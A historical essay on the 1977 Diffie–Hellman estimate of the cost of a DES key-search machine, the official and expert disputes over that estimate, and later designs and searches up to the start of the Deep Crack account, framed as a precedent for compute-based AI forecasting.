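# The 1977 estimate of the cost of breaking DES, the 1998 machine that broke it, and their use as a precedent for forecasting AI from computing power

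## The 56-bit key and Diffie and Hellman's cost estimate

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a cipher that the United States government adopted in 1977 to protect unclassified computer data. That year Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two cryptographers at Stanford University, published an estimate that a special-purpose machine costing about $20 million could find any DES key in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found one in 56 hours with a machine that cost under $250,000.

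Diffie and Hellman worked out how much computation a task needed, then asked when that much computation would be affordable. Forecasts of AI capabilities from computing power are made in the same two steps, so the DES case may be a precedent for them.

### Keys and exhaustive search

A cipher turns a readable message (the plaintext) into an unreadable one (the ciphertext) under the control of a secret number, the key. Diffie and Hellman (1979), in *Privacy and Authentication*, compare this to a combination lock on a safe. Anyone can buy the lock and study its mechanism, so all the security lies in the combination. DES takes 64 bits of plaintext at a time and puts them through sixteen rounds of scrambling, and the key determines what each round does. A bit is a 0 or a 1, and a DES key has 56 of them, so the number of possible keys is

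2^56 = 72,057,594,037,927,936, or about 7.2 × 10^16.

Exhaustive key search, or brute force, means trying these keys until one works. The attacker needs a way to recognise the right key, and the simplest is to have a matched pair, a block of plaintext and its ciphertext. The machine encrypts the plaintext under each key in turn until the result matches the ciphertext. On average, it finds the right key halfway through the search. A wrong key can match by accident, but a 64-bit block has 2^64 possible values, so a search through all 2^56 keys should produce only 2^56 ÷ 2^64 = 1/256 false matches on average. A second pair rules out any that appear.

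Matched pairs are fairly easy to get, because business forms and computer programs have fixed wording in predictable places, and a company may encrypt a press release a few days before publishing it. The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), which ran the DES project, accepted this kind of attack as a fair test of the cipher.

An attacker can sometimes find the key without a pair. Hellman (1980), in *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, points to the check bit that ASCII, the standard computer alphabet, attaches to each character. A DES block holds eight characters, so decrypting a block with a wrong key gives eight correct check bits only about once in 256 tries. About ten blocks of ciphertext are therefore enough to identify the right key.

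### How IBM, NBS and NSA produced DES

NBS, the Commerce Department agency now called NIST, started the project in 1972. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a short official history, little expertise in encryption then existed outside military and intelligence organisations. The bureau's first public call for algorithms, in May 1973, produced none that met its criteria. IBM answered the second, in August 1974, with a cipher from a research programme it had begun in the late 1960s. NBS asked the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, to evaluate the design. NSA recommended several changes, and IBM altered the cipher's central substitution tables.

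NBS published the proposed algorithm on 17 March 1975 and asked for comments. It held two workshops in 1976 and then issued the standard without modification on 15 January 1977 (Smid and Branstad 1988, *The Data Encryption Standard*). Both men worked at NBS, and Dennis Branstad had led the project.

The length of the key drew criticism from the start. An earlier IBM design had used 128 bits. In *Foreword to Cracking DES*, Diffie (1998) recalls suspecting that NSA would not want a national standard it could not read, but would be badly embarrassed if caught endorsing a weak one. When the proposal came out, he thought NSA had solved this problem with a cipher that might itself be sound but had few enough keys to make a search hard rather than impossible. Diffie was guessing at NSA's motive, and the cost estimate doesn't depend on his guess.

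### The $20 million calculation

The design consists of a million identical custom chips, each testing one key every microsecond. A single such chip would need about 2,280 years to try every key. A million of them, each working through its own slice of the keys, give

10^6 chips × 10^6 keys per second each = 10^12 keys per second

7.2 × 10^16 keys ÷ 10^12 keys per second = 72,000 seconds = 20 hours.

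That is the time needed to try every key, and the average search takes 10 hours. Diffie handed out a draft of the paper at an NBS workshop in August 1976, and Meissner (1976) gives the same two figures in a summary of the draft in *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology*. *Privacy and Authentication* assumes the same machine but rounds the number of keys up to 10^17, so it gets 10^5 seconds, or 28 hours, which it calls "about one day".

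The estimate starts from the price of a chip. Meissner mentions a $10 chip in passing, in an objection from someone who doubted that it could do the job. Industry charts shown at the workshop also put mass-produced chips in the $10 range. A million chips at $10 each cost $10 million, and Diffie and Hellman doubled this to cover power supplies, control circuitry and the rest of the machine, for a total of $20 million.

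To get a cost per key, they spread the price over the machine's working life. The draft's figure is about $5,000 per key, and Hellman repeats it with a throughput of two keys a day. Over five years, the period he uses for a later machine of his own, the arithmetic runs

$20 million ÷ 1,826 days = about $11,000 per day

$11,000 ÷ 2 keys per day = about $5,500 per key.

At one key every 10 hours, each key costs $4,600, so $5,000 is a fair round number. That figure excludes staff, repairs and electricity, and it applies only if the owner has about 4,000 keys worth finding over the five years. An intelligence agency might well have that many, but anyone who wanted a single key would still have to pay for the whole machine.

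### How the estimate moved

By Diffie's account, he first thought that a machine able to break DES in a week would cost $650 million. Hellman then took up the problem, and "before we were through" the estimate had fallen to $20 million for a machine that could do it in a day.

Two documents from May 1975 show the thinking at an intermediate stage. Diffie (1975), in *Preliminary Remarks on the National Bureau of Standards Proposed Standard Encryption Algorithm*, called the key size "at best barely adequate" and judged that a search machine would strain the budget of a large intelligence organisation but probably not exceed it. He then imagined a future chip that did one encryption per microsecond and cost a dollar. A quarter of a million of these would cost well under $1 million and find a key in about a day on average. (On his own numbers it is nearer a day and a half.)

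The same month, Saltzer (1975) estimated in *Some Comments on the NBS Standard Encryption Algorithm*, an informal MIT note, that 100,000 chips at $10 each, or $1 million in total, could complete a search in ten days. Saltzer thought ten days "a little too close for comfort".

In a letter to NBS on 22 October 1975, which Smid and Branstad quote, Hellman described the proposed standard as "probably secure against commercial assault" but possibly "extremely vulnerable to attack by an intelligence organization". The letter already included the estimate of a million chips, each testing a million keys per second, and a cost of $20 million. The same numbers appear in the August 1976 draft and in the published paper, Diffie and Hellman (1977), *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard*.

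Dividing each price by the search rate, the number of keys a machine tests per second, puts the estimates on one scale.

| Date | Estimate | Price | Search rate (keys per second) | Dollars per million keys per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 1975 | Diffie's first figure | $650 million | 1.2 × 10^11 | about 5,500 |
| May 1975 | Diffie, imagined $1 chip | under $1 million | 2.5 × 10^11 | under 4 |
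| May 1975 | Saltzer, chips only | $1 million | 10^11 | 10 |
| October 1975 to 1977 | Hellman's letter, then the draft and the paper | $20 million | 10^12 | 20 |

The estimate fell by a factor of about 270 from the first row to the last, in the seven months between the publication of the proposed cipher and Hellman's letter. (The factor is about 230 if the final "day" means 24 hours instead of 20.) Falling chip prices can explain only a small part of this, since even at the rapid rate that Diffie and Hellman assumed, seven months would cut costs by only about a quarter. The rest must have come from a different idea of what to build and what the parts would cost, but Diffie gives no breakdown.

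Saltzer also chose $10 and one microsecond, which is some reassurance that the final numbers weren't unusual. But he assumed both values for the sake of argument, so his note doesn't confirm that anyone could make such a chip.

### Two forecasts

The paper's argument contains two predictions, and either could be wrong without the other. The first, in the 1976 draft, is that an attacker could build the $20 million machine with the technology of the time. The second is that prices would fall a hundredfold in ten years. The draft predicted that the cost per key would fall from $5,000 to perhaps $50, and *Privacy and Authentication* applied the same fall to the machine, from $20 million to $200,000 "within the decade". That rate amounts to a halving roughly every 18 months.

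The deadline is a little vague. Ten years from the draft is 1986, ten years from the paper is 1987, and "within the decade", written in 1979, could mean as late as 1989.

The price forecast starts from the feasibility forecast, so errors in the feasibility forecast carry over. If the machine would really have cost $200 million in 1977, the $200,000 machine arrives five years late even if the forecast rate of decline is correct. If the starting price is too low by a factor of two, the delay is only 18 months. Because the price falls exponentially, a large error in the starting price causes a fairly modest error in the date.

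The price forecast mattered more for the policy question. Diffie and Hellman granted that at $20 million only a large intelligence organisation could build the machine covertly. The banks and businesses that NBS intended the standard for might reasonably not have worried much about that, but criminals and business competitors could afford a $200,000 machine.

Diffie also said at the August workshop that someone might build a large parallel computer for legitimate purposes and later divert it to code breaking. He thought this unlikely within ten years but expected that such a computer might well exist in less than 25.

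### The margin of safety

Each extra bit doubles the number of keys. Eight more bits would therefore have multiplied the price of a one-day machine by 256, from $20 million to about $5 billion, and eight fewer would have cut it to about $78,000. Diffie and Hellman, as quoted by Smid and Branstad, argued that the longer key would "appear to outstrip even the intelligence agencies' budgets", while the shorter one would expose the system to "almost any reasonable sized organization". By these estimates, 56 bits was within the narrow range of key lengths that governments could afford to break but companies could not.

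Each added bit doubles the cost of searching every key. If computing costs halve every 18 months, one added bit offsets 18 months of falling costs, and eight bits offset twelve years. A 56-bit key in 1989 would then be about as weak as a 48-bit key in 1977.

A shortcut attack, one that finds the key with far less work than trying them all, would use up the margin immediately. *Privacy and Authentication* gives the example of a method that recovers ten bits of the key. The remaining search is 1,024 times smaller, so the machine costs about $20,000 and each key about $5. Diffie and Hellman had found one small saving. If every bit of both the plaintext and the key is flipped, DES produces the original ciphertext with every bit flipped. An attacker who holds the ciphertexts of two opposite plaintexts can therefore test two keys with one encryption, which halves the work. They had also noticed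 suspicious regularities in the substitution tables and thought that further study might reduce the search substantially. NBS and NSA replied that they knew of no way to exploit the regularities.

Hellman's 1980 method runs through the keys once in advance, which takes about a year, and stores a selection of the results on tape. Each key then costs around $10 to find instead of $5,000, a larger saving than a decade of the predicted fall in hardware costs would have brought. The method works only if the attacker can obtain the encryption of a particular block of plaintext, and common ways of chaining blocks together can defeat it.

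Diffie and Hellman proposed a longer key, of 128 to 256 bits. At 128 bits the million-chip machine would need about 10^19 years, and by the 18-month rule the extra 72 bits would postpone the danger by 108 years. The change would burden legitimate users very little. Diffie pointed out at the August workshop that the sixteen rounds already use 768 bits of key material, all derived from the same 56, so the design had plenty of room for more. Only about a fifth of the circuitry handled the key.

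Some of the engineers present disagreed. They said that DES was already close to the limit of what would fit on one chip, and that a longer key might delay products by a year or two. Julian Bigelow of the Institute for Advanced Study suspected that a longer key would also need more computing time to mix properly. Still, a two-year delay looks small compared with a century of protection. Smid and Branstad write that prospective users and vendors agreed the key could have been longer at little additional cost.

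### The authors' answers on engineering

A machine with a million chips working together would have been extraordinary in 1976, and participants at the workshop pressed Diffie on whether it would run. Meissner records his replies.

Diffie said that controlling a million chips would not pose the usual difficulty of large parallel computers. In most of them the processors must exchange intermediate results, and the wiring and coordination get harder as the machine grows. In a key search each chip needs only its slice of the keys and the matched pair. It reports to a supervising unit and never communicates with its neighbours, so adding more chips doesn't make each one harder to manage.

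His answer on reliability also relied on the chips' independence. Some chips would certainly fail during a run, but a failure would spoil the search only if that chip held the slice with the right key. The workshop heard that commercial-grade chips failed permanently at a rate of about 0.3% per thousand hours, which is 60 failures among a million chips in 20 hours. Temporary faults were 20 to 30 times as common, so there might be 1,800 of them. Even if every fault ruined a whole slice, the chance of missing the key would be about 0.2%, and the operator could run the search again. The design also included self-testing circuits and spare parts, and the time estimates allowed for repairs. Bigelow raised a better objection, that this calculation would not cover an error common to many chips, such as loading the plaintext wrongly. A trial run with a known key should catch most such mistakes.

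Diffie and Hellman estimated that the machine would fill 100 cabinets of 10,000 chips each and draw 400 kilowatts in total, compared with 250 kilowatts for the STAR, a supercomputer of the day. That is 0.4 watts per chip, which is plausible for the technology they had in mind. A chip with 5,000 logic gates, each using one to two picojoules per operation and switching 30 million times a second, needs 0.15 to 0.3 watts. Electricity would hardly have affected the cost per key, since an average search would use 4,000 kilowatt-hours, or $200 worth at five cents per kilowatt-hour.

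When asked whether anyone could build such a thing in secret, Diffie said this worried him less, because NSA could get what it needed through its existing channels.

Speed was the hardest point. One participant objected that a $10 chip would take 40 microseconds per key, which would stretch the 20-hour search to 33 days. Diffie replied that the bureau's own DES hardware was a poor guide because it took 8 microseconds to encrypt a block and another 26 to load and unload it, whereas a search chip would rarely need to move data in or out. To get from 8 microseconds down to one, he relied on a manufacturing process called silicon-on-sapphire, which could run at 30 megahertz. That gives 30 clock ticks per key, or just under two for each of the sixteen rounds, and some at the workshop wondered whether the clock would have to run twice as fast. Silicon-on-sapphire was the fastest process the workshop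 compared, but also the most expensive, at about six times the price of the cheapest. The $20 million total required that speed from a $10 chip.

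## What NBS, IBM and NSA said it would take

The engineers at the August 1976 workshop did not think anyone could yet buy such a chip. According to Meissner, a buyer could get high speed, low power or low cost, but not all three in one device. Over the next two decades, officials and outside experts raised three objections to the Stanford estimate: the machine would cost more, it would come later, and nobody would bother to build it. They often treated these as one objection, but each needs different evidence.

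### The workshop's six machines

About 20 people from outside NBS attended on 30 and 31 August. They included staff from the computer makers Burroughs, Control Data and Sperry Rand, the chip maker Motorola, Bell Telephone Laboratories, NASA and the Army. Diffie was there, but the attendance list includes nobody from IBM, which designed DES, or from NSA, the government's code-breaking agency, so neither took part in the estimate that NBS later relied on.

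After Diffie presented the million-chip machine, the participants split into two groups. Irving Wieselman of Dataproducts led one, which forecast the price and speed of chips. Henry McDonald of Bell Labs led the other, which sketched complete machines. They had the rest of Monday afternoon and part of Tuesday morning to prepare their reports. In the closing discussion, Julian Bigelow asked for confidence levels, and the participants added them as percentages. These were therefore quick judgements, but they show which designs the engineers trusted.

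| Machine | Start and finish | Cost | Exhaustion time | Chance of success | Dollars per million keys per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing STAR supercomputer, modified | 1976–78 | $9–11 million | 23–91 years | none given | 90,000–440,000 |
| Future supercomputer, modified | 1981–82 | $10–12 million | 5–12 years | 60–70% | 22,000–63,000 |
| 1,000 cards of standard chips | 1977–79 | $4 million | 9 years | 70% | 16,000 |
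| 200 fast pipelined processors | 1976–82 | $13.5 million | 3 months | 60% | 1,350 |
| Experimental superconducting circuits | 1985–90 | $50 million | 20 hours | 10% | 50 |
| One million custom chips | 1983–90 | $72 million | 20 hours | 10–20% | 72 |

The last column follows from the others and uses the earlier scale, on which Diffie and Hellman's machine comes to $20.

The workshop's executive summary mentions only the one-day machines, which it estimates would cost several tens of millions of dollars and not be available before 1990. But the engineers gave a 60% chance to a $13.5 million machine that would try every key in three months and could be running by 1982. It would find a key every six weeks on average, or eight or nine a year. An intelligence agency with a few very valuable targets might have settled for that, at two thirds of the price of Diffie's machine. Searching all the keys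 in a day would have taken 100 times as much of the same equipment, at about $1.35 billion. So the engineers mostly doubted the cheap, fast chip and were fairly confident about slower machines that used parts they knew.

### Where the panel and Diffie parted

The $72 million machine is Diffie and Hellman's design with different prices. McDonald's group allowed $50 million for chips at $50 each, $20 million for 10,000 circuit cards and $2 million for development. With Diffie's $10 chip the total would have been $32 million, so the price of the chip accounts for $40 million of the $52 million difference between the two estimates.

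Durrell Hillis of Motorola defended the higher price. A million chips was not an unusual order, since Rockwell was making two to three million calculator chips a month, but the $10 price applied to a design that a factory produced at a million a year for about four years. For a single order of a million, the participants expected to pay $50 to $100 per chip, and they doubted that a supplier would accept the order. Bigelow wondered whether a customer could order five million, take the first million and disappear. Hillis thought this very unlikely, because the supplier would investigate such a buyer carefully.

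The workshop did allow that an adversary could get round the problem by using a foreign factory under its control. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to a company or a criminal gang than to a government with its own supplier.

The chip specialists came fairly close to Diffie on speed. Wieselman's group reported that chips made with the technology of the day would take 40 or 160 microseconds per key, depending on the manufacturer. They agreed that a silicon-on-sapphire chip could test a key in one microsecond, but not yet. Hillis said that only RCA could supply so many of these chips within a year or two, and that RCA was four or five years away from being able to. That would make the chips available in 1980 or 1981, while Diffie and Hellman had said that current technology was enough.

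McDonald's group started its million-chip project later still, in 1983, and allowed seven years for it. This is hard to reconcile with another of Wieselman's forecasts. His group expected, with 80% confidence, that by about 1986 a $10 chip would test a key in half a microsecond. Half a million of these chips would match the speed of the $72 million machine, and even at $50 to $100 each they would cost $25–50 million. If such a chip was likely by 1986, the 10–20% chance for the whole machine in 1990 presumably reflected doubts about buying, assembling and running so many parts. Diffie had tried to answer some of these doubts by pointing out that the chips work independently.

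The estimates of power consumption differed by a factor of 30. McDonald's group expected the chips to draw 3 megawatts and the cooling another 9, compared with 400 kilowatts for Diffie's design. Wieselman's group considered three watts per chip the practical limit for a fast chip, whereas Diffie had assumed 0.4. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, 12 megawatts for ten hours costs $6,000, so electricity alone would have cost more per key than the $5,000 that Diffie and Hellman had calculated for the machine.

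### Forecasts from trends

McDonald also made a forecast of a quite different kind. He imagined a machine of 1,000 devices in ten bays of equipment, for about $1 million, with each device taking 4 microseconds per key. (The table prices a machine like this at $4 million, half of it for development.) It would need about nine years to try every key, some 4,000 times too long. But the ratio of processing speed to power had been improving tenfold every four years. After eight years, in 1984, the same machine would be 100 times faster:

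9.14 years ÷ 100 = 33 days.

McDonald thought that "a little ingenuity" might soon improve on this. His trend reaches a factor of 4,000 after 14 or 15 years, which puts a one-day search for about $1 million around 1991. That is almost exactly when his own group expected to finish a $72 million machine, which it gave little chance of success. The group based its figure on parts and a project schedule, while McDonald extended a curve. A weakness of his method is that the curve measured speed against power consumption, and he simply assumed that the price would stay the same. Still, McDonald chaired the group that produced the official estimate, and his own forecast was not far from Diffie and Hellman's.

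At a second NBS workshop in September 1976, Hellman complained that the August estimates ignored the falling cost of computing, which he said dropped by a factor of ten every five years. Bigelow replied that the estimates did account for it. McDonald's rate of decline was faster than Hellman's. Nobody at either workshop seems to have argued that progress would be much slower, so the dispute over dates came mainly from different starting points.

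Diffie warned that within 25 years someone might divert a large parallel computer, built for legitimate work, to code breaking. He gave no derivation, but his figure is consistent with the same table. A modified STAR would have needed 23 to 91 years for a full search, which is 10,000 to 40,000 times longer than 20 hours. At Hellman's rate, computers would close that gap in 20 to 23 years, or between 1996 and 1999. The objection that no one would bother to spend millions on a code-breaking machine does not apply here, because the computer would already have been built for other work.

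### Whether anyone would build it, and how long the key had to last

IBM did attend the September workshop. Hellman asked why NBS had not consulted the company in August, since IBM's own estimates for a search machine seemed significantly lower than the panel's. Alan Konheim of IBM answered that IBM's figures left out the cost of development. Walter Tuchman, who had led the DES design team at IBM, then gave his personal opinion. He thought that the machine would cost IBM ten times Hellman's $20 million, that it could not be ready before 1981, that it would probably fail, and that nobody would try to build it (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977, *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security*).

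Tuchman's price, which he did not break down, was nearly three times the August panel's, but his earliest date was nine years sooner. Even a $200 million starting price would have delayed Diffie and Hellman's cheap machine by only five years. His last point was the strongest if true, but it was a guess about what governments would do in secret, and no one at IBM was well placed to make it.

Seymour Jeffery of NBS considered 56 bits adequate against any threat costing less than $50 million, and perhaps not above that. By this test, the key would be inadequate if breaking it cost $20 million but not if it cost $72 million, so its adequacy depended a good deal on the price of a chip.

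Robert Morris of Bell Labs judged DES adequate against attackers with purely economic motives, but not against those with political or military aims. Hellman had made much the same distinction in his 1975 letter, and he told the September workshop that DES was probably the best standard then available. Morris and his colleagues Neil Sloane and Aaron Wyner found that DES had little safety margin whichever of the rival price estimates was right.

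Most of the mathematicians' group accepted 56 bits, although some vigorously disagreed. The group also agreed that 48 bits would have been unacceptable, but on Hellman's trend a 56-bit key would be as weak by about 1988 as a 48-bit key was then.

NSA put very little on the record. In June 1977 it sent NBS comments on an outside company's analysis of DES, which Branstad and colleagues reprint. It called the key length adequate for the application. Its only comment on the $20 million estimate was that the NBS workshop, which NSA had not joined, had disputed the figure. NSA probably knew the most about such machines, but it gave no estimate of its own.

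Other official judgements concerned how long the key would last. According to Smid and Branstad, prospective users and vendors considered it adequate for 10 to 15 years, and NIST gives the original estimate as 15. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) reported that an overwhelming majority of the scientists its staff consulted expected it to last at least 5 to 10 years. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data* (1987) gives a longer figure, based on Branstad telling its staff in 1986 that researchers at NBS and NSA had originally expected the technology to last until the late 1990s. This deserves less weight because he was recalling it years later.

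These lifetimes are fairly close to Diffie and Hellman's forecast. A key adequate for 10 to 15 years from 1977 would expire between 1987 and 1992, and the critics expected the $200,000 machine between 1986 and 1989. The main disagreement was over whether that was long enough. NBS promised a review every five years. The critics answered that some data would stay sensitive for longer than that, and that a widely used standard would be very hard to replace.

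The workshop's numbers also changed as others repeated them. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wrote that most participants had suggested machines costing $10–12 million, which would take between six months and ten years to try every key. NBS had used the estimate of a $72 million machine to reassure people, but two years later it was the most alarming figure in the committee's account, which attributed it to one scientist arguing from rapidly changing technology. Meissner's report presents it as a group estimate and gives the machine a 10–20% chance of success.

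IBM's position hardened. Hellman had written that DES was only marginally secure and would be "totally insecure within ten years". Tuchman (1979), in *Hellman presents no shortcut solutions to the DES*, called this "totally wrong". He argued that Hellman's method of storing results in advance was just another way of trying every key. That may be a fair description of the method, but Hellman's forecast also relied on hardware prices falling, which they could do whether or not there was a shortcut. Tuchman did not propose a date of his own.

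Nine years later, Smid and Branstad still referred to "the tens of millions of dollars required to break the DES". They did not derive the figure, which matches the panel's 1976 estimate. If the cost of computing had fallen tenfold every five years, as Hellman said, a $72 million machine of 1976 would have cost about $300,000 by 1988. Smid and Branstad's main argument was that an attacker could get into most systems for much less by other means. That could well be true of a thief who wants one company's data, but it is less persuasive for an agency that could use the same machine against thousands of keys.

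### The dispute in the 1990s

By the mid-1990s the argument had moved to export policy. The government generally limited exported mass-market software to 40-bit keys and allowed 56-bit DES only in certain cases. In November 1995, seven cryptographers and computer scientists met in Chicago, with support from the Business Software Alliance, to work out what key lengths were safe. They published their conclusions in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996).

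They compared two kinds of hardware. A reprogrammable chip that anyone could buy for $200 tested 30 million DES keys per second. A custom chip would test 200 million and cost $10, although the buyer would first have to pay for its design.

| Budget | Reprogrammable chips, average time per DES key | Custom chips, average time per DES key |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 556 days | none given |
| $300,000 | 19 days | 3 hours |
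| $10 million | 13 hours | 6 minutes |
| $300 million | none given | 12 seconds |

The times for custom chips are consistent with each $10 chip costing $20 once installed, the same doubling Diffie and Hellman had used. At that price, the capacity to test a million keys per second costs 10 cents, one 200th of their 1977 figure. Blaze and colleagues recommended keys of at least 75 bits for immediate use and 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for 20 years. About 14 of the 15 extra bits allow for 20 years of falling computing costs, at roughly the rate Diffie and Hellman had assumed.

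In June 1996 members of Congress received an unsigned four-page reply, apparently from NSA. It said that a custom chip typically cost the agency about $1,000, not $10, and that the first machine would take about $10 million in research and development. It argued that large machines slow down as connections multiply, and that heat limits their size. Its own estimate used a general-purpose Cray supercomputer costing $30 million, which would need 453 days to try every DES key. That works out to about $16,000 for each million keys tried per second, or 160,000 times the figure for custom chips.

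Two of the report's authors answered that the $10 figure came from a commercial manufacturer's quotation for a moderate-size order of a search chip designed in 1993. They suggested that NSA could save money by changing suppliers. They also repeated Diffie's 1976 argument that connections are not a problem because the chips work independently, and added that one of their co-authors already built search machines on that principle for clients including the FBI. A quotation for a specific design is better evidence than an average over unspecified chips. But it covers only manufacture, and they did not answer the point about development, which Konheim had also raised 20 years earlier and which matters a lot to anyone who builds only one machine.

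Even at NSA's prices, a government could afford to break DES. If a $1,000 chip tests 200 million keys per second, 5,000 of them would match the speed of Diffie and Hellman's machine. They would cost $5 million, or $15 million with development.

Officials made their case to Congress in 1997 and 1998, when they wanted companies to adopt key recovery, a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key. According to the House Committee on International Relations' *1997 Congressional Hearings* (1997), William Crowell, deputy director of NSA, testified on 8 May that users and public safety officials "cannot rely on brute force techniques". He and Louis Freeh, director of the FBI, went further at a closed hearing on 26 June. A mailing-list notice, *HIR_hear Crypto Hearing Transcript* (1997), announced the release of the declassified transcript the following month, and EFF's *Overview*, the first chapter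 of its 1998 book, reprints excerpts.

Freeh told the committee that thousands of computers working for four months might decrypt one message, and that this would be useless in a kidnapping. Crowell cited a group of volunteers who had just found a DES key over the Internet with 78,000 computers in 96 days. He said the same effort would have taken 7,000 years against a 64-bit key. That figure is about 100 times too high. A 64-bit key has 256 times as many possible values as DES's 56-bit key, and 256 times 96 days is 67 years. In March 1998 Robert Litt of the Justice Department told a Senate subcommittee that decrypting one 56-bit message had taken 14,000 Pentium-level computers over four months. He said such resources were not available to the FBI, let alone to a local police department.

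All these figures are for ordinary computers. EFF, which was campaigning against the government's policy and building its own search machine, called the testimony deceptive for that reason and concluded that the officials were either lying or incompetent. The technical criticism is sound. If Blaze and colleagues were right, a $300,000 machine would have found Freeh's key in about three hours, and NSA had apparently been disputing the price of custom chips only a year before. The accusation of lying is harder to establish, because Crowell may have told the committee about special-purpose machines in private. He said that law enforcement had no brute-force solution, and the passage after that is blacked out in the released transcript.

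## The later designs and machines that tested the forecasts

The public record contains no working key-search machine before 1998. For two decades, people could check the 1970s forecasts only against engineers' later estimates of what such a machine would cost with the parts then available.

### Paper designs, 1981 to 1997

Robert Jueneman of Satellite Business Systems made the boldest forecast. According to Diffie, he predicted in 1981 that a $500,000 machine would find a key every hour by 1985, and that a $10 million machine would find one in two seconds by 1995. The 1985 machine would cost 5 cents for each million keys tested per second, 1/400 of the figure for the 1977 machine. Diffie calls the 1995 forecast "remarkably close" to an estimate made fifteen years later, presumably the one by Blaze and colleagues. But they estimated that a $10 million machine would take six minutes, 180 times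 as long as Jueneman predicted.

Frank Hoornaert, Jo Goubert and Yvo Desmedt published a far more modest design in 1984. Clayton, in *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*, gives the price of their chip as $40 and its speed as 1.13 million keys per second. With $1 million worth of chips,

$1 million ÷ $40 = 25,000 chips

25,000 × 1.13 million = 2.8 × 10^10 keys per second

7.2 × 10^16 ÷ 2.8 × 10^10 = 2.55 million seconds, or about 30 days.

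In *Breaking One Million DES Keys*, written in the 1980s, Desmedt (1998) rounds this to a maximum of four weeks. He also repeats the criticism that Diffie and Hellman ignored size and power consumption, although they had estimated both.

The chip nearly matched the one Diffie and Hellman had described, but it came seven years later and cost four times as much. Search capacity cost $35 for each million keys per second. It would have cost about 80 cents if prices had fallen from $20 at the rate Diffie and Hellman predicted. Desmedt pointed out that the chip had only about 10,000 transistors and was not the best that industry could make, so a determined buyer might have done somewhat better.

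Desmedt proposed using one search to find many keys. If a million intercepted messages all contain the same block of plaintext, such as part of "Yours Sincerely", a machine can compare each trial encryption with all of them at once. He estimated that a $3 million machine with added memory would find about a million keys in four weeks. If it ran for five years, each key would cost less than 5 cents, far below the $50 that Diffie and Hellman had forecast for about that time. But for finding one particular key, it was no faster than Hoornaert's machine and cost three times as much.

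Estimates in the early 1990s were still close to the 1977 figure. Gilles Garon and Richard Outerbridge calculated in 1991 that a $1 million machine in 1995 would take nine days to find a key. Hans Eberle's 1992 design, which used $300 gallium arsenide chips, would take eight days with a machine of the same price. In January 1993 Steven Bellovin of AT&T Bell Laboratories wrote in a newsgroup that he didn't think the forecast of a $200,000 machine had held up, because such sophisticated chips cost too much.

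Seven months later Michael Wiener of Bell-Northern Research priced a much faster chip at $10.50. The design in Wiener (1993), in *Efficient DES Key Search*, has separate circuits for each of the sixteen rounds of DES, arranged like an assembly line. Sixteen keys are in progress at any time, and the chip finishes one on every tick of its clock. At 50 megahertz, that is 50 million keys per second. Diffie and Hellman's chip would have taken 30 ticks per key at 30 megahertz, so the assembly line accounts for a factor of 30 and the faster clock for less than two. Wiener's chip needed about 26,000 logic gates, compared with their 5,000, but used almost the same power, 0.45 watts. For $1 million he could have 57,600 of them, with boards, cabinets and controllers:

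57,600 × 50 million = 2.88 × 10^12 keys per second

7.2 × 10^16 ÷ 2.88 × 10^12 = 25,000 seconds, or about 7 hours.

Wiener first estimated that the average search would take 3.5 hours. In an update also titled *Efficient DES Key Search*, Wiener (1997) calculates that a new version of the chip would be six times faster for the same price, which cuts the average to 35 minutes.

| Design | Price | Average search | Dollars per million keys per second |
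|---|---|---|---|
| Hoornaert, 1984 | $1 million (chips only) | 15 days | 35 |
| Garon and Outerbridge, for 1995 | $1 million | 9 days | 22 |
| Eberle, 1992 | $1 million (chips only) | 8 days | 19 |
| Wiener, 1993 | $1 million | 3.5 hours | 0.35 |
| Wiener, 1997 | $1 million | 35 minutes | 0.06 |

The estimated cost barely changed for eight years, then fell by a factor of 55 between 1992 and 1993, far more than the price of chips did. Wiener attributed the difference between his design and Eberle's mainly to pipelining, the assembly-line method, and to a cheaper chip.

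### What a priced design can prove

Wiener complained that many earlier claims about search machines were impossible to verify. He designed his chip down to the individual gates, chose a mature manufacturing process and published the details so that any chip engineer could check the speed and price. Such a design can show that a machine needs no new technology and roughly what its parts would cost, but not that the assembled machine would work first time or that a small customer would get the same prices. Wiener's price of $10.50 per chip applied to orders of at least 10,000, and he had no plans to build a machine.

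Less detailed estimates are easier to get wrong. Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, at Berkeley, programmed DES into reprogrammable chips of the kind that Blaze and colleagues had priced in 1996. According to Clayton, Goldberg and Wagner concluded that Blaze and colleagues had overestimated what those chips could do.

Another difficulty is development costs, which Wiener put at about $500,000, for three people working ten months plus support, and left out of his table of machine prices. The omission would hardly matter for a $20 million machine, but a $200,000 machine costs $700,000 if its owner has to pay for the design and builds only one. Diffie and Hellman had divided the price of a large machine by 100, but the cost of designing a chip doesn't shrink in proportion.

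### The internet searches

In January 1997 the company RSA offered a prize for finding a DES key. Volunteers coordinated by Rocke Verser won it that June, using ordinary computers connected over the Internet. Clayton gives their peak speed as 7 billion keys per second, with up to 14,000 machines taking part in a day. He says they had searched 51.8% of the keys when they found the right one, whereas Diffie says 25%, so the two accounts imply different average speeds.

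RSA repeated the contest in January 1998. A group called distributed.net found the key in 39 days, searching an average of 19 billion keys per second. They were unlucky and had to search 88% of the keys. Diffie calculated that they would have found the first contest's key within a month.

Software is a poor way to search for DES keys. Wiener estimated in 1997 that 21 of his updated chips would have searched as fast as the entire network that won the first contest. Diffie noted that a public network of volunteers is also useless for reading someone's messages in secret. Still, the computers cost the organisers nothing, because their owners had bought them for other purposes.

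### Deep Crack

EFF first planned to use a large machine full of reprogrammable chips, the kind engineers use to simulate new processors, but never got access to one. It then turned to Paul Kocher of Cryptography Research, who knew hardware designers who could make custom chips cheaply in batches of a few thousand. Fewer than ten people worked on the project, none full-time. They housed the machine, usually called Deep Crack, in old Sun computer cabinets.

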